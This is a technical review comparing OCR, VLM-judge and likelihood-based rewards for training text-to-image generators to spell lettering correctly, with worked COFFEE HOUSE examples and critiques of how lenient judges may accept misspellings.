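But expectations about language can still affect the reading. The recognisers in both generations use attention across the whole line, so the prediction for one strip can depend on letters elsewhere. During training, PP-OCRv6 also has a second decoder, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an implicit language model. Both decoders share the part of the network that processes the image. Merging repeated characters can also hide a misspelling. If no blank separates two of the Fs in COFFFEE, the engine returns COFFEE.

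Zhang and colleagues, who develop PP-OCR at Baidu, tested hallucination on their own test set, counting outputs that were correct and contained no invented text. The largest PP-OCRv6 scored 93.2%, compared with 85.0% for Kimi-K2.6, the best VLM, and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. The team attributes the gap to the way the models decode. Decoding cannot be the whole explanation, because the smallest PP-OCRv6 also uses CTC and scored only 86.8%. The published results do not include PP-OCRv5.

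The evidence about PP-OCRv5 is therefore mostly indirect. The recognition model in the original Flow-GRPO reward is also unknown, because the instructions from Liu and colleagues specify version 2.9.1 of the PaddleOCR toolkit but not the model. A developer could test any of these engines by rendering a few thousand misspelled words in clean type and counting how many the engine corrects.

Some developers keep the string-matching rules but replace the OCR engine with a vision-language model. verl-omni's *FlowGRPO Trainer* (2026), a guide for a training library, uses Qwen3-VL-8B as the reader when training the generator Qwen-Image. The library's scoring function for such readers (*Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.genrm_ocr*) also ignores case and spaces and accepts the requested string anywhere in the transcription. The choice of reader matters because Qwen3-VL-8B corrected about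 a fifth of the misspelled words when reading the generated scenes of Cheng, Wu and Chang.

### What a string cannot show

A malformed letter that the OCR engine still recognises, such as the E with four arms, gets the full score no matter how strict the string comparison is. The string also doesn't include the font, colour and position that a prompt may specify.

OCR engines can also make the opposite error and misread correct text when the lettering is stylised. On the artistic lettering in the PP-OCRv6 team's own benchmark, the smaller PP-OCRv5 model was right 54.0% of the time and the larger one 64.0%, compared with 85.1% for the larger model on printed English. The largest PP-OCRv6 model scored 71.2% on artistic text, only slightly above Qwen3-VL-235B at 69.6%. A VLM may therefore be better at reading correctly spelled decorative signs, perhaps partly because of its strong bias towards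 likely words.

When an OCR engine misreads some lettering styles more often than others, training favors the styles it reads correctly. Suppose a prompt asks for COFFEE HOUSE in ornate script, and all four images in a group spell it correctly. Three use plain capitals, which the engine reads correctly. The fourth uses the requested script, which the engine reads as CQFFFE HOVSE, for a score of 0.727. Before division by the standard deviation, the plain signs each get an advantage of +0.068 and the script sign gets −0.205. Training on these rewards teaches the generator to ignore the requested style.

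## Showing the judge the requested words or hiding them

A VLM may read ornate script better than an OCR engine, but a developer who uses one has to decide whether to show it the requested words. *TextAlign* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the judge the wording and asks it to report defects. Researchers at Arena and the University of California, Los Angeles, who further trained the generator Ideogram 4, hide the prompt from the model that reads the image and use code to compare its reading with the requested text.

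### Eight flags from three calls

Cui and colleagues argue that a single OCR score cannot distinguish the different ways lettering goes wrong. Their judge, Qwen3.5-9B, therefore examines each image in three separate calls, which cover the whole image, its words and its characters. Every call includes the requested wording, and together the calls return eight yes-or-no flags.

| Call | Flag | When the judge should raise it |
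|---|---|---|
| Whole image | No text | The image has no recognisable text |
| Whole image | Misshapen character | A character is the right one but has a badly distorted outline, such as broken strokes |
| Words | Dropped word | A requested word is missing |
| Words | Added word | The image has a word that nobody requested |
| Words | Replaced word | Another word stands in for a requested one, usually with two or more wrong characters |
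| Characters | Dropped character | A word lacks a character but is otherwise intact |
| Characters | Added character | A word has an extra character but is otherwise intact |
| Characters | Replaced character | A word has the right length and exactly one wrong character |

The reward is the share of flags that report no defect:

reward = (8 − number of flags raised) / 8

The researchers discard an image if the code cannot parse the answer to any of the three calls. A sign that reads COFFEF HOUSE should raise only the flag for a replaced character, so its reward should be 7/8 = 0.875. If the judge misreads the sign as COFFEE HOUSE, it raises no flag and the reward is 1.

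One wrong letter lowers the reward by 0.125 however long the text is, whereas under edit similarity the penalty shrinks as the text gets longer. But the flag doesn't record the number of errors, so a poster with one misspelled word gets the same reward as a poster with ten, when each misspelled word has a single wrong letter.

### A blind transcription with a graded score

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports that the additional training could substantially degrade Ideogram 4's text rendering, which is why the researchers added a reward for lettering. Before training, they extract from each prompt the pieces of text it asks for, which they call spans. During training, a VLM transcribes all the visible text without seeing the prompt, and code scores each span:

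score = 0.5 × exact + 0.3 × partial + 0.2 × recall

"Exact" is 1 if the span appears word for word anywhere in the transcription, and 0 otherwise. "Partial" is a fuzzy measure of string similarity; *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* gives no formula for it. "Recall" is the share of the span's tokens that appear anywhere in the transcription. The reward for an image is the average over its spans, and prompts that request no text do not count.

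Suppose that "partial" is edit similarity ignoring spaces and that each word is one token. If the VLM transcribes the COFFEF HOUSE sign literally, "exact" is 0, "partial" is 0.909, and "recall" is 0.5 because only HOUSE matches. The score is 0.3 × 0.909 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.373. If the VLM transcribes the sign as COFFEE HOUSE, the score is 1.

The next table applies both rewards to a request for COFFEE HOUSE. It assumes that the TextAlign judge detects every defect and that the Ideogram 4 reader copies every letter literally.

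| Lettering in the image | TextAlign flags raised | TextAlign reward | Ideogram 4 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| COFFEE HOUSE | None | 1 | 1 |
| COFFEF HOUSE | Replaced character | 0.875 | 0.373 |
| COFEFE HOUSE | Replaced word | 0.875 | 0.345 |
| CQFFFE HOVSE | Replaced word, replaced character | 0.75 | 0.218 |
| COFFEE HOUSEE | Added character | 0.875 | 0.873 |
| COFFEE | Dropped word | 0.875 | 0.264 |
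| COFFEE HOUSE with a four-armed E | Misshapen character | 0.875 | 1 |
| No lettering | No text, dropped word | 0.75 | 0 |

The Ideogram 4 reward separates a correct sign from a near-miss much more sharply. In a group of the first four signs, COFFEF HOUSE scores 0.111 below the group mean, so training discourages it. It scores exactly the mean under TextAlign and slightly above it under plain edit similarity. But like the Flow-GRPO reward, the Ideogram 4 reward is lenient towards COFFEE HOUSEE.

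TextAlign can penalise the four-armed E, which a transcription cannot record. Oddly, because its weights are equal, an image with no lettering scores the same as one that reads CQFFFE HOVSE.

The steeper score does not protect against a judge that reads misspelled words as correct. If a judge accepts a fifth of the COFFEF HOUSE signs as correct, the average gap between those signs and correct ones shrinks by a fifth under either reward. Both training methods rescale rewards by their spread, so starting with a wider gap helps little.

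In the additional training of Ideogram 4, one judge still received the requested words. This judge, Qwen3.6-27B, is used for another part of the reward and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions based on the prompt and the image. For a logo prompt, one question is whether the text "MaurzTV" is clearly visible. Because the judge is given the expected name, it could still give credit to a misspelled logo.

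The original Ideogram 4 scored 1204 on Arena's leaderboard, where people compare pairs of images without knowing which model made them, and the version with additional training scored 1224. People vote on the whole image, not only the lettering. The researchers used the lettering reward in all their Ideogram 4 training runs, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

### Why the requested words may sway a judge

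In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested what ten VLMs do when the text supplied with an image contradicts it. They used 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, visual mathematics problems and the brands of web pages shown in screenshots. Each question came with a text that supported the right answer, supported a wrong one, or was irrelevant. A sentence before the text warned the models that the text might contain errors.

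The researchers looked only at questions where a model's answer from the image alone differed from its answer from the text alone. When the model then had both, they calculated

text preference = answers that follow the text / (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the image)

The table shows some of the results with misleading text, in per cent.

| Model | Documents, accuracy without added text | Documents, accuracy with misleading text | Documents, text preference | Brands, accuracy without added text | Brands, accuracy with misleading text | Brands, text preference |
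|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0 | 84.6 | 3.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 73.6 | 18.0 | 88.7 | 89.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5 | 57.5 | 37.4 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 3.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 74.0 | 38.4 | 57.2 | 87.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.6 | 10.0 | 87.8 | 78.6 | 55.3 | 59.2 |

Qwen2-VL-7B was the best of these models at reading documents without added text, yet misleading text lowered its score by 33 points. Instructions made little difference, as its average text preference was 16.8% when told to focus on the text and 14.2% when told to focus on the image. Phi3.5 followed the text more when the text came before the image. Models were also more likely to follow the text when their confidence was high for the text and low for the image. A judge is in a similar position when it sees blurred lettering next to a clearly typed request.

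Deng and colleagues did not test lettering or ask any model to judge spelling. Their misleading texts made false claims about the image, whereas a requested wording only specifies what the sign should say, and the judge's task is to look for differences between the two. The brand results are another reason for caution, because Qwen2-VL-7B hardly ever followed misleading text when identifying a company from a screenshot. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples reduced the bias, raising the same model's accuracy on photograph questions with misleading text from 50.8% to 82.7%.

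*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to comparing one judge with and without a hint, although it concerns counting. The researchers showed three 7-billion-parameter models photographs of objects and kept only the images that a model counted correctly when asked a neutral question. They then asked the model to describe one to five more objects than the image contained, such as four waterlilies where there were three. The models went along with the wrong number in 43%, 57% and 64% of cases.

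When an image contained two to four objects, the models usually resisted prompts that gave the wrong count, and most of their failures came when the prompt was off by one. Similarly, near-miss spellings, which differ from the request by a letter or two, may mislead judges more often than gibberish does. With more than four objects, the models were less confident in their own counts and followed the prompt in up to 80–90% of cases.

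The researchers traced the behaviour to a few attention heads, components that pass information from one part of the input to another. When they replaced the output of three to ten selected heads with its average, the models followed the wrong number in only 1% to 10% of cases. Replacing the output of randomly chosen heads changed little. Two of the models share a language model but have different visual encoders, and half of their ten most influential heads were the same. This suggests that the tendency to copy from the prompt comes mainly from the language model.

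A judge with COFFEE in its input could copy the word in the same way. The risk seems highest in TextAlign's call about words, where the VLM sees the request while it extracts the text from the image, removes punctuation and aligns the result with the request. But the acceptance rate for misspelled signs could be much lower than in these counting results, because "Describe the four waterlilies" states the wrong number as fact, whereas a question about defects invites the judge to disagree.

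### The missing comparison

Searches of arXiv found no experiment that tests one judge on the same images of lettering both with and without telling it the requested words. *SemVink* (2025) asks models what text an optical illusion hides and, if a model misses it, names the text in a second question. Because the named text is always in the image, the test can show whether a hint helps a model find a word but not whether it makes the model accept a wrong one.

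The 781 scenes of Cheng and colleagues would suit such an experiment, since each contains a known misspelling and 15 models have already transcribed them without being shown the intended word. A developer could ask the same models whether the marked text reads as the requested word, such as "dolphin", and compare the acceptance rates. The experiment would also need correctly spelled signs in difficult fonts, because knowing the expected word may help a judge recognise them. If it does, showing the words would reduce false rejections but increase false acceptances.

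A judge prompt in *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (2026) asks the judge to compare a generated image of white text on black with a reference image. The prompt includes the requested caption "for reference only" and tells the judge not to use it to infer missing text and to choose the lower score when uncertain. The rule about uncertainty could help with blurred letters, but it has no effect if the judge confidently reads COFFEF as COFFEE. The ban on inference may not achieve much either, given how little instructions changed Qwen2-VL-7B's preference for text.

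Some of TextAlign's flags do not require the judge to see the requested words. The six flags for words and characters depend only on the requested text and the text in the image, so code could compute them from a blind transcription. A separate call could ask about misshapen characters without naming the expected text. This would keep the main advantage of the flags without showing the judge the requested words.

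### What hiding the words leaves in place

A judge that never sees the requested words cannot copy them, but it can still correct a misspelling from its knowledge of spelling and the scene. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested corrected misspelled signs without seeing the requested words.

When the researchers gave four of the models only a crop of the target, such corrections became much rarer. GPT-5.2 returned the usual spelling for 5.63% of the crops, compared with 29.58% of the full images, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 3.59% compared with 12.16%. Part of the improvement may come from enlarging small text in the crops. Developers who use blind transcription can add cropping with little effort if they know where the lettering is.

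The remaining errors fit a preference for familiar words. Cheng and colleagues used a small language model, DistilGPT2, to estimate how much more likely the usual spelling was than the one on the sign, and sorted the full images into five groups by this difference. On average, the 15 models returned the usual spelling 20.47% of the time in the lowest group and 38.03% in the highest.

The rate also rose with word length, from 14.27% for words of four or five characters to 45.02% for words of ten or more. But in the Amazon group's highlighted-word test, Qwen3-VL-4B restored scrambled words only when they were short. The difference probably comes from the kind of misspelling. Scrambling makes a long word hard to recognise, while the small edits in these scenes leave most of its letters in place. When an image generator almost spells a word correctly, its errors are more like the small edits.

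Blurred text made every model worse. GPT-5.5 returned the usual spelling for 19.46% of the clear targets and 40.20% of the moderately blurred ones. Reasoning did not help. On clear targets, Qwen3-VL-8B returned the usual spelling 19.46% of the time without a reasoning stage and 37.90% with one. In one case the reasoning version first transcribed the printed letters as "uher", then changed its answer to "usher". At 235 billion parameters, the versions with and without reasoning hardly differed.

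### TextAlign's results

Cui and colleagues trained three generators with GRPO and also with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses the reward only to pick a better and a worse image for the same prompt. The table gives edit similarity and exact accuracy, the share of images whose set of words matches the request in any order.

| Generator | Similarity, untrained | Similarity, DPO | Similarity, GRPO | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, GRPO |
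|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | 0.5876 | 0.5903 | 0.6028 | 0.1019 | 0.1161 | 0.1306 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.5768 | 0.5925 | 0.6075 | 0.1667 | 0.1778 | 0.2037 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.8739 | 0.8830 | 0.8893 | 0.5278 | 0.5352 | 0.5648 |

Both methods improved every generator on both measures, but the gains are small. Z-Image's scores in each of the ten image categories are consistent with 54 images per category, or 540 in all. GRPO would then have raised its number of correct images from 285 to 305. If the two sets of images were independent samples, the 95% interval for this gain would run from about −2 to +10 percentage points. The fact that all three generators improved is better evidence than any single figure.

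The researchers also trained FLUX and Z-Image without one group of flags at a time.

| Flags used in training | FLUX, similarity | FLUX, accuracy | Z-Image, similarity | Z-Image, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.6075 | 0.1926 | 0.8893 | 0.5648 |
| Without whole-image flags | 0.5839 | 0.1722 | 0.8841 | 0.5371 |
| Without word flags | 0.5877 | 0.1648 | 0.8998 | 0.5407 |
| Without character flags | 0.5723 | 0.1889 | 0.8785 | 0.5167 |
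| Untrained generator | 0.5768 | 0.1667 | 0.8739 | 0.5278 |

Without the character flags, FLUX's similarity of 0.5723 was slightly below the untrained model's 0.5768. The researchers take this as evidence that feedback on individual characters is important. But FLUX's accuracy was almost as high without those flags as with all eight, which is evidence against this. Z-Image had its highest similarity without the word flags. These differences are too small and inconsistent to establish what each group of flags contributes. The full FLUX model's accuracy is also uncertain, because the main results list it as 0.2037 and the ablation lists it as 0.1926.

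### Is the evaluation independent of the reward?

Cui and colleagues describe their metrics as "fully decoupled" from the reward. For the main results, they read the text with PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, which is a different model from the judge and transcribes the text instead of filling in flags. But it is also a VLM, and *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* reports that altered text raised the word error rate of VLMs specialised for transcription by 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points, compared with less than 0.8 for traditional OCR engines. If the judge and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 both read a misspelling as correct, it would earn a full reward in training and count as a success in the evaluation.

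With such a reader, measured accuracy could also rise when true accuracy has not. Suppose a generator spells half its signs correctly both before and after training, and the reader reads 20% of near-misses as correct but no gibberish. If training raises the share of near-misses among the wrong signs from 20% to 60%, measured accuracy rises from 52% to 56%, a gain about the size of Z-Image's. The results don't show that this happened, but a second reading by a traditional OCR engine would have made it easier to rule out.

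The LongText-Bench evaluation is not independent of training, because it uses Qwen3.5-9B, the default training judge, to read the text. Z-Image's English score rose from 0.9267 to 0.9407 and FLUX's from 0.6378 to 0.6794. The model has a different task in the benchmark, but the same learned spelling patterns influence its output in both.

In the human preference study, people rather than a model judged how faithfully the images rendered the text and how well the lettering fitted the picture. The generators trained with GRPO received more votes than their untrained versions on both questions, and the trained Z-Image did best overall. This is the strongest evidence that the improvement is visible to people. But the votes do not measure the share of correctly spelled signs, since a voter may prefer a crisp COFFEF to a smeared COFFEE.

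## A reward based on how well a model can recite the prompt

TextAlign and the Ideogram 4 reward both need a VLM to write an answer that code can turn into a score. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) instead shows a VLM the generated image and measures how much probability the VLM assigns to the original prompt, so no written answer is needed.

### How the reward is calculated

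The VLM is Qwen3-VL-32B, and its weights stay fixed throughout. It receives the image x, a fixed query q ("Describe this image in detail.") and then the prompt c, as if the model had written the prompt in reply. The reward is the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens:

R(x, c) = (1 / |c|) × Σ log P(c_t | x, q, c_1 … c_{t−1})

Here |c| is the number of tokens in the prompt. The reward is the same as the likelihood score from the first section, except for the query. It is also the negative of the loss that VLMs minimise in training, so the team expects it to draw on everything the model has learned about matching images with text.

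The model never transcribes the text in the image. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the model can process all the tokens at once because the text to be scored already exists. Code then looks up the probability of the prompt's token at each position. If the model assigns COFFEF a higher probability than COFFEE, the reward falls, but nothing records the alternative and the calculation continues as though the model had written COFFEE. The same image always gets the same reward because nothing is sampled.

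The training prompts are captions, typically 200 to 400 English words long, that Qwen3-VL-32B wrote for about 100,000 images in response to the same query. Each training round generates eight images for each of 32 captions. The training algorithm, Advantage Weighted Matching, compares each reward with the group's mean, as GRPO does, but updates the generator differently.

### What happens to one misspelled word

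Liu and colleagues did not measure how the reward responds to a single wrong letter, so what follows is analysis with invented numbers.

Suppose a caption describes a café front with a wooden sign that reads COFFEE HOUSE. When the model assigns a probability to COFFEE, its input already includes the caption's mention of the café and the sign, so the word is likely regardless of what the image shows. If the caption repeats the shop's name later, the second mention is even easier to predict.

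The next table uses the earlier example, in which the image makes the last letter of COFFEF 100 times as likely to be F as E. For a correctly spelled sign, the image makes E 100 times as likely as F. The calculation treats each letter as a token and includes only E and F as possible last letters.

| What the preceding text suggests | Probability of E, correct sign | Probability of E, COFFEF sign | Difference in log-probability | Difference in reward, 300-token prompt |
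|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither letter | 0.990 | 0.010 | 4.6 | 0.015 |
| E, by 10 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.091 | 2.4 | 0.008 |
| E, by 1,000 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.095 | 0.0003 |

If the model strongly expects the correct word, most of the penalty for a misspelling disappears before averaging. Averaging then divides what remains by the length of the prompt. If a misspelling lowers one token's log-probability by 2.3, a tenfold drop in probability, the reward falls by 2.3 / 300, or about 0.008, for a 300-token prompt and by 0.115 for a 20-token prompt. With 300 tokens, an image can make up for the misspelling by making the other tokens less than 1% more probable on average.

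The reward should work better for random strings, product codes and unusual names than for common words, because these are hard to guess from the text alone, so the image has more influence.

The probabilities also contain information that a transcription loses. In the last row, a model using greedy decoding would write COFFEE for both signs, so any reward based on the transcription would be identical, but the likelihood reward differs slightly. Similarly, if the malformed shape of the E with four arms makes E a little less probable, the reward falls a little.

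### Why small differences can still count

The size of a reward matters less than how it compares with the rewards of other images for the same prompt. *Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a nearly identical reward called SpectraReward, uses this to answer the worry about language priors. The prompt's log-probability without any image, log P(prompt), is the same for every image in a group. Subtracting it to correct the score would therefore make no difference once the group mean is subtracted.

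The argument correctly shows that an easily predicted word gives no image in the group an unearned advantage. But subtraction does not restore the sensitivity lost in the last row of the table, where the expectation has already shrunk the difference between the correct and the misspelled sign to 0.095. If the model's visual encoder does not distinguish the two signs at all, the difference is zero and stays zero after subtraction.

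Rewards for different prompts have no shared term to cancel, so the raw score is unsuitable for a benchmark. Lin and colleagues found that a language model that ignored the image could often pick the right caption when the wrong ones were implausible sentences. They correct for this by dividing the score by the probability of the text alone, raised to an adjustable power. They estimate that probability by showing the model images of random noise.

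Within a group, a difference of 0.008 remains after the subtraction. Whether it helps depends on how much the rest of the reward varies. If the other tokens make the rewards in a group vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, a correctly spelled image outranks a misspelled one in about 61% of pairs, assuming a normal distribution.

A reward that only slightly favors better lettering can still improve a generator. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *CANDOR*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward that uses no VLM and measures how much the prompt helps the generator remove noise added to its own image. On the Flow-GRPO lettering prompts, this reward ranked the better of two images higher in only 63% of pairs, but training on it raised the average PaddleOCR score from 0.63 to 0.70.

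An earlier version of the idea, which rewards images that the generator can denoise accurately, ranked pairs correctly 51% of the time, little better than chance. Simple images are easier to denoise, and within a group this outweighed every other difference between images. When Lee and colleagues trained on this reward with their own settings, the lettering score fell to 0.45 and the images became simpler. With a caption likelihood, spelling could be outweighed for a different reason, because most of a 300-token caption describes objects, colours and positions. An image with the right chairs and a misspelled sign may therefore outrank one with the wrong chairs and a correct sign. That ranking may be fair for the picture as a whole, but it teaches the generator the wrong spelling.

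Huang and colleagues also worried that long prompts dilute a local error. They tried standardising each token's score across the group before averaging, so that a position with small differences counts as much as one with large differences. On long prompts from TIIF-Bench, a benchmark of how well images follow instructions, this lowered the model's score from 84.3 to 82.1. Using one standard deviation for all tokens raised it to 85.1 but lowered the scores on two other tests, and the team kept the plain average. Standardising each position has the drawback of also enlarging meaningless variation at the hundreds of positions where nothing is wrong.

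They did check that the likelihood falls at the word the image gets wrong. When an image showed five cats instead of two, the drop was mainly at "Two", and when a chair replaced a guitar, it was at "guitar". Each test used four pairs of images, and neither test involved lettering.

Text scores on TIIF-Bench suggest that generators still learn some lettering despite dilution. After PromptEcho training on general captions, Z-Image's score rose from 93.2 to 99.1 on short prompts and from 89.6 to 95.0 on long ones. With SpectraReward, the weaker generator BAGEL rose from 33.0 to 67.0 on short prompts and from 40.7 to 58.8 on long ones. But BAGEL had a lot of room to improve by fixing missing or garbled text, which is easier to detect than a wrong letter. The graders were also VLMs, GPT-4o for Z-Image and GPT-4.1 for BAGEL, and GPT-4o missed the errors in about half of the misspelled images in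 Liang and Zhang's test.

### Asking the same model for a score

Liu and colleagues compared their reward with InferScore, the score Qwen3-VL-32B gives when asked to rate each image. They used Z-Image as the generator and changed only the reward.

| Benchmark | Z-Image, untrained | Trained with PromptEcho | Trained with InferScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| DPG-Bench | 86.90 | 87.92 | 86.86 |
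| TIIF-Bench, short prompts | 84.91 | 88.50 | 82.40 |
| TIIF-Bench, long prompts | 83.16 | 88.94 | 84.64 |

Gemini 3 Flash also compared images from the trained and untrained generators on 2,000 captions of the kind used in training. The PromptEcho version won 61.5% of comparisons and lost 34.7%. The InferScore version won 28.0%, lost 31.3% and tied 40.8%.

The team says that InferScore suffers from hallucinations and random variation in the sampled answers. They consider it a bigger problem that the VLM often gives all the images for a prompt the same score, which makes every advantage zero. The many ties fit this explanation, since a generator that receives little usable feedback will change little. However, the paper doesn't include the wording of the InferScore prompt, and a better prompt might have worked better. It also doesn't report how often scores were tied, hallucinated or different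 on a second attempt.

Coarse scores are probably not the whole explanation. When Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL on scores from 1 to 5, GenEval fell from 84.0 to 77.7. They also asked whether the image shows the prompt and used the probability of "yes" as the reward, which varies continuously and involves no sampling. GenEval still fell slightly, to 83.1, while using the likelihood of the prompt as the reward raised it to 89.5. Answering a question about the whole prompt, rather than predicting its words, seems to make the judgment less useful.

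None of these comparisons measures spelling, so they do not show that a likelihood reward works better than a blind transcription or an OCR engine for training a generator to render text.

### The poster experiment

The one experiment devoted to lettering uses an internal Alibaba model that makes e-commerce posters. The published examples mostly contain Chinese text. The team changed the query to tell the VLM to recognise all the designed marketing text, ignore words printed on the products, and return four lists in a structured format: main title, subtitle, selling points and other text. The text to be recited is now the requested wording, which the team extracts from the poster instructions in the same format with a separate prompt. The reward is the average log-probability of that text.

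This removes most of the dilution. If the structured text has 40 tokens, a drop of 2.3 at one of them lowers the average by 0.058, more than seven times as much as in a 300-token caption. The field names and brackets still carry no information about spelling, because they are almost certain whatever the poster shows. The format may also penalise correct lettering, because each line of a title is a separate list item. A correctly spelled title that breaks in a different place from the requested one makes the expected text less probable. Extra text in the image can lower the reward only indirectly, by making the model less likely to end a list where the expected text does.

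The model also sees part of the requested text, even though the query omits it, because its input includes every earlier character of the expected text when it scores the next one. Marketing slogans are full of stock phrases, so later characters may be easy to predict.

On 5,000 test samples, the share of images with entirely correct text rose from 68% to 75%. The sampling error on that difference is small, roughly two percentage points either way. The only baseline is the same generator before training. Without a run that used an OCR reward, a blind transcription or InferScore, it is unclear whether the gain came from the likelihood reward in particular or from training on any lettering reward. The paper also shows four posters before and after training and reports fewer missing strokes and wrong characters. However, it lists domains where the VLM lacks expertise as a limitation of the method,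 and one of its two examples is recognising subtle errors in text.

### The inspection prompt

The 68% and 75% come from another VLM, Qwen3.5-Plus, which the team chose for its ability to recognise Chinese characters. Its prompt describes a strict inspector who is "extremely sensitive to text details". The model must extract the text that the poster prompt requires, recognise the text in the image, compare the two character by character, and give 1 if there are no errors and 0 otherwise. Repeated, missing and extra text count as errors. A poster whose prompt requests no text gets 1 automatically.

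The answer has four fields, in this order: the expected text, the text found, the reasoning and the score. The grader writes COFFEE HOUSE as the expected text immediately before it reports the text it finds on the sign. It can easily repeat the previous field, especially when the letters are blurred or almost right. If it reports COFFEE HOUSE for a sign that reads COFFEF HOUSE, it then compares two identical strings character by character, and the strict instructions lead to a score of 1.

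Putting the expected text first could also help the grader locate the relevant words, because a poster shows product packaging that the grader should ignore. The order may matter less if Qwen3.5-Plus reasons before it fills in the fields, which the paper doesn't specify. Hiding the expected wording would take a blind transcription in a separate call, as in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, because the grader's input includes the poster prompt whichever of the first two fields comes first. Alibaba's developers could at least use code to compare those two fields and catch cases where the grader reports a difference and still gives 1.

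Liu and colleagues report no check of the grader against human readers or an OCR engine. The grader and the model that supplies the reward are different, but both belong to the Qwen family and may misread the same characters. Suppose the generator's true accuracy is 60% before training, and the grader accepts every correct poster and 20% of the faulty ones. Measured accuracy would then be 68%. After training, it would be 75% if the grader still accepted 20% of faulty posters and true accuracy had risen to about 69%, a larger gain than the published one. It would also be 75% if true accuracy had stayed at 60% and the remaining errors had become subtle enough for the grader to accept 37.5% of them. The before-and-after posters make it unlikely that accuracy did not improve at all, but the published figures fit both cases. Having people who do not know the requested wording read a few hundred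 posters from each version would distinguish the two.

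## Training a reader to mark malformed characters

Zhu and colleagues trained TextPecker, a VLM that marks malformed characters in its transcription, because existing VLMs and OCR engines detected so few of them. They use it to score benchmarks and to reward image generators during training.

### The training data

TextPecker was trained on about 1.4 million items, each a whole image or a region paired with its transcription. Just under half come from image generators and were annotated by people. Another 39% contain synthetic Chinese text with broken characters, and the remaining 13% contain synthetic text without flaws. The dataset is public as *TextPecker-1.5M*.

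The synthetic items were added mainly for Chinese, which has more than 8,000 characters, each with strokes arranged in two dimensions, so annotators could not cover all the ways a generator might get them wrong. The team's software stores each character as an ordered list of strokes and applies the same deletions, swaps and insertions as in the test set, alone or combined. It then draws the characters in one of 976 fonts without noise or blur, so the strokes stay visible.

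When trained on only the annotated images, the version based on Qwen3-VL-8B became much better at spotting flaws in Chinese, but the share of well-formed Chinese text it returned fell from about 94% to 84%. Adding the synthetic items raised that share to 97% and the precision of its flaw detection from 0.643 to 0.874. The model had probably been marking intact characters as broken, and the synthetic items gave it more examples of both intact and broken characters.

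One annotated transcription in the supplement to the TextPecker paper begins "The Smithsonnian Instiuton". Labels like this should teach a reader to copy slight misspellings, although Zhu and colleagues did not measure how often TextPecker corrects a misspelled word when transcribing it.

### The two parts of the reward

The first part scores the wording. The code pairs each requested word with a word in the transcription, choosing the pairing with the smallest total difference. The difference between two words is their edit distance divided by the length of the longer one. Every word left without a partner counts as one full error:

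wording score = 1 − (sum of differences + unpaired words) / number of words in the longer text

The supplement shows the calculation for an image of a farmers' market. The prompt asked for 25 words and the generator left out seven. Two other words each differed by one character, because the transcription contained a full stop and an apostrophe that the comparison text lacked. Each of these differences adds 1/8 to the error total. The score is 1 − (7 + 0.125 + 0.125) / 25 = 0.71, as published.

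The second part scores the shapes of the letters:

structural score = clip(1 − 5 × malformed characters / all characters, 0, 1)

Clipping sets values below 0 to 0. Strong generators rarely malform a letter, so without the factor of 5 a single flaw would hardly change the score. Once a fifth of the characters are malformed, the structural score is 0. The reward is the average of the two parts.

The next table applies this reward to a request for COFFEE HOUSE, counting each marker as one character.

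| Lettering and markers | Wording score | Structural score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| COFFEE HOUSE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HOUSE COFFEE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| COFFEF HOUSE in clean letters | 0.917 | 1 | 0.958 |
| COFFEE HOUSE OPEN | 0.667 | 1 | 0.833 |
| COFFEE HOUSE, one E marked as malformed | 0.917 | 0.545 | 0.731 |
| COFFEE HOUSE, two letters of COFFEE and one of HOUSE marked | 0.733 | 0 | 0.367 |

TextPecker's reward deducts 0.269 for a marked letter and 0.042 for a clean misspelling, about a sixth as much. Plain edit similarity with a literal reader would deduct 0.091 for the misspelling. TextPecker's reward therefore mainly penalizes badly shaped letters. A false marker also lowers a correct sign's score well below that of a sign reading COFFEF HOUSE.

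Neither the structural score nor the wording score is enough alone. In the supplement, a comic panel full of wrong but mostly well-formed words, such as "REMOTANTE" and "EXPELLENT", scores 0.992 on structure and 0.478 on wording. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (2026) found something similar with a reward that checks the components of each Chinese character. The version that compared the components with the OCR engine's reading got the highest structural score, 0.980, but matching that reading does not guarantee that the image contains the requested text.

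### How well the trained reader finds flaws

On whole English images, the Qwen3-VL-8B version of TextPecker had a detection F1 of 0.862, and the InternVL3-8B version had 0.870. The Chinese scores were 0.925 and 0.927. Both versions also transcribed better than before. The share of well-formed English text they returned rose from 80.7% to 91.8% for the Qwen version and from 75.9% to 94.4% for the InternVL version.

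Recall was higher than precision in English, at 0.969 and 0.777 for the Qwen version. If these figures count images, as assumed earlier for GPT-5, the reader marked something in about 125 images for every 100 that contained a flaw. It missed about 3 of the flawed images and marked about 28 that had no flaw.

The test images came from the same generators as the training images, and annotators labelled both sets by the same procedure. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested on images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which was not used to make the training data.

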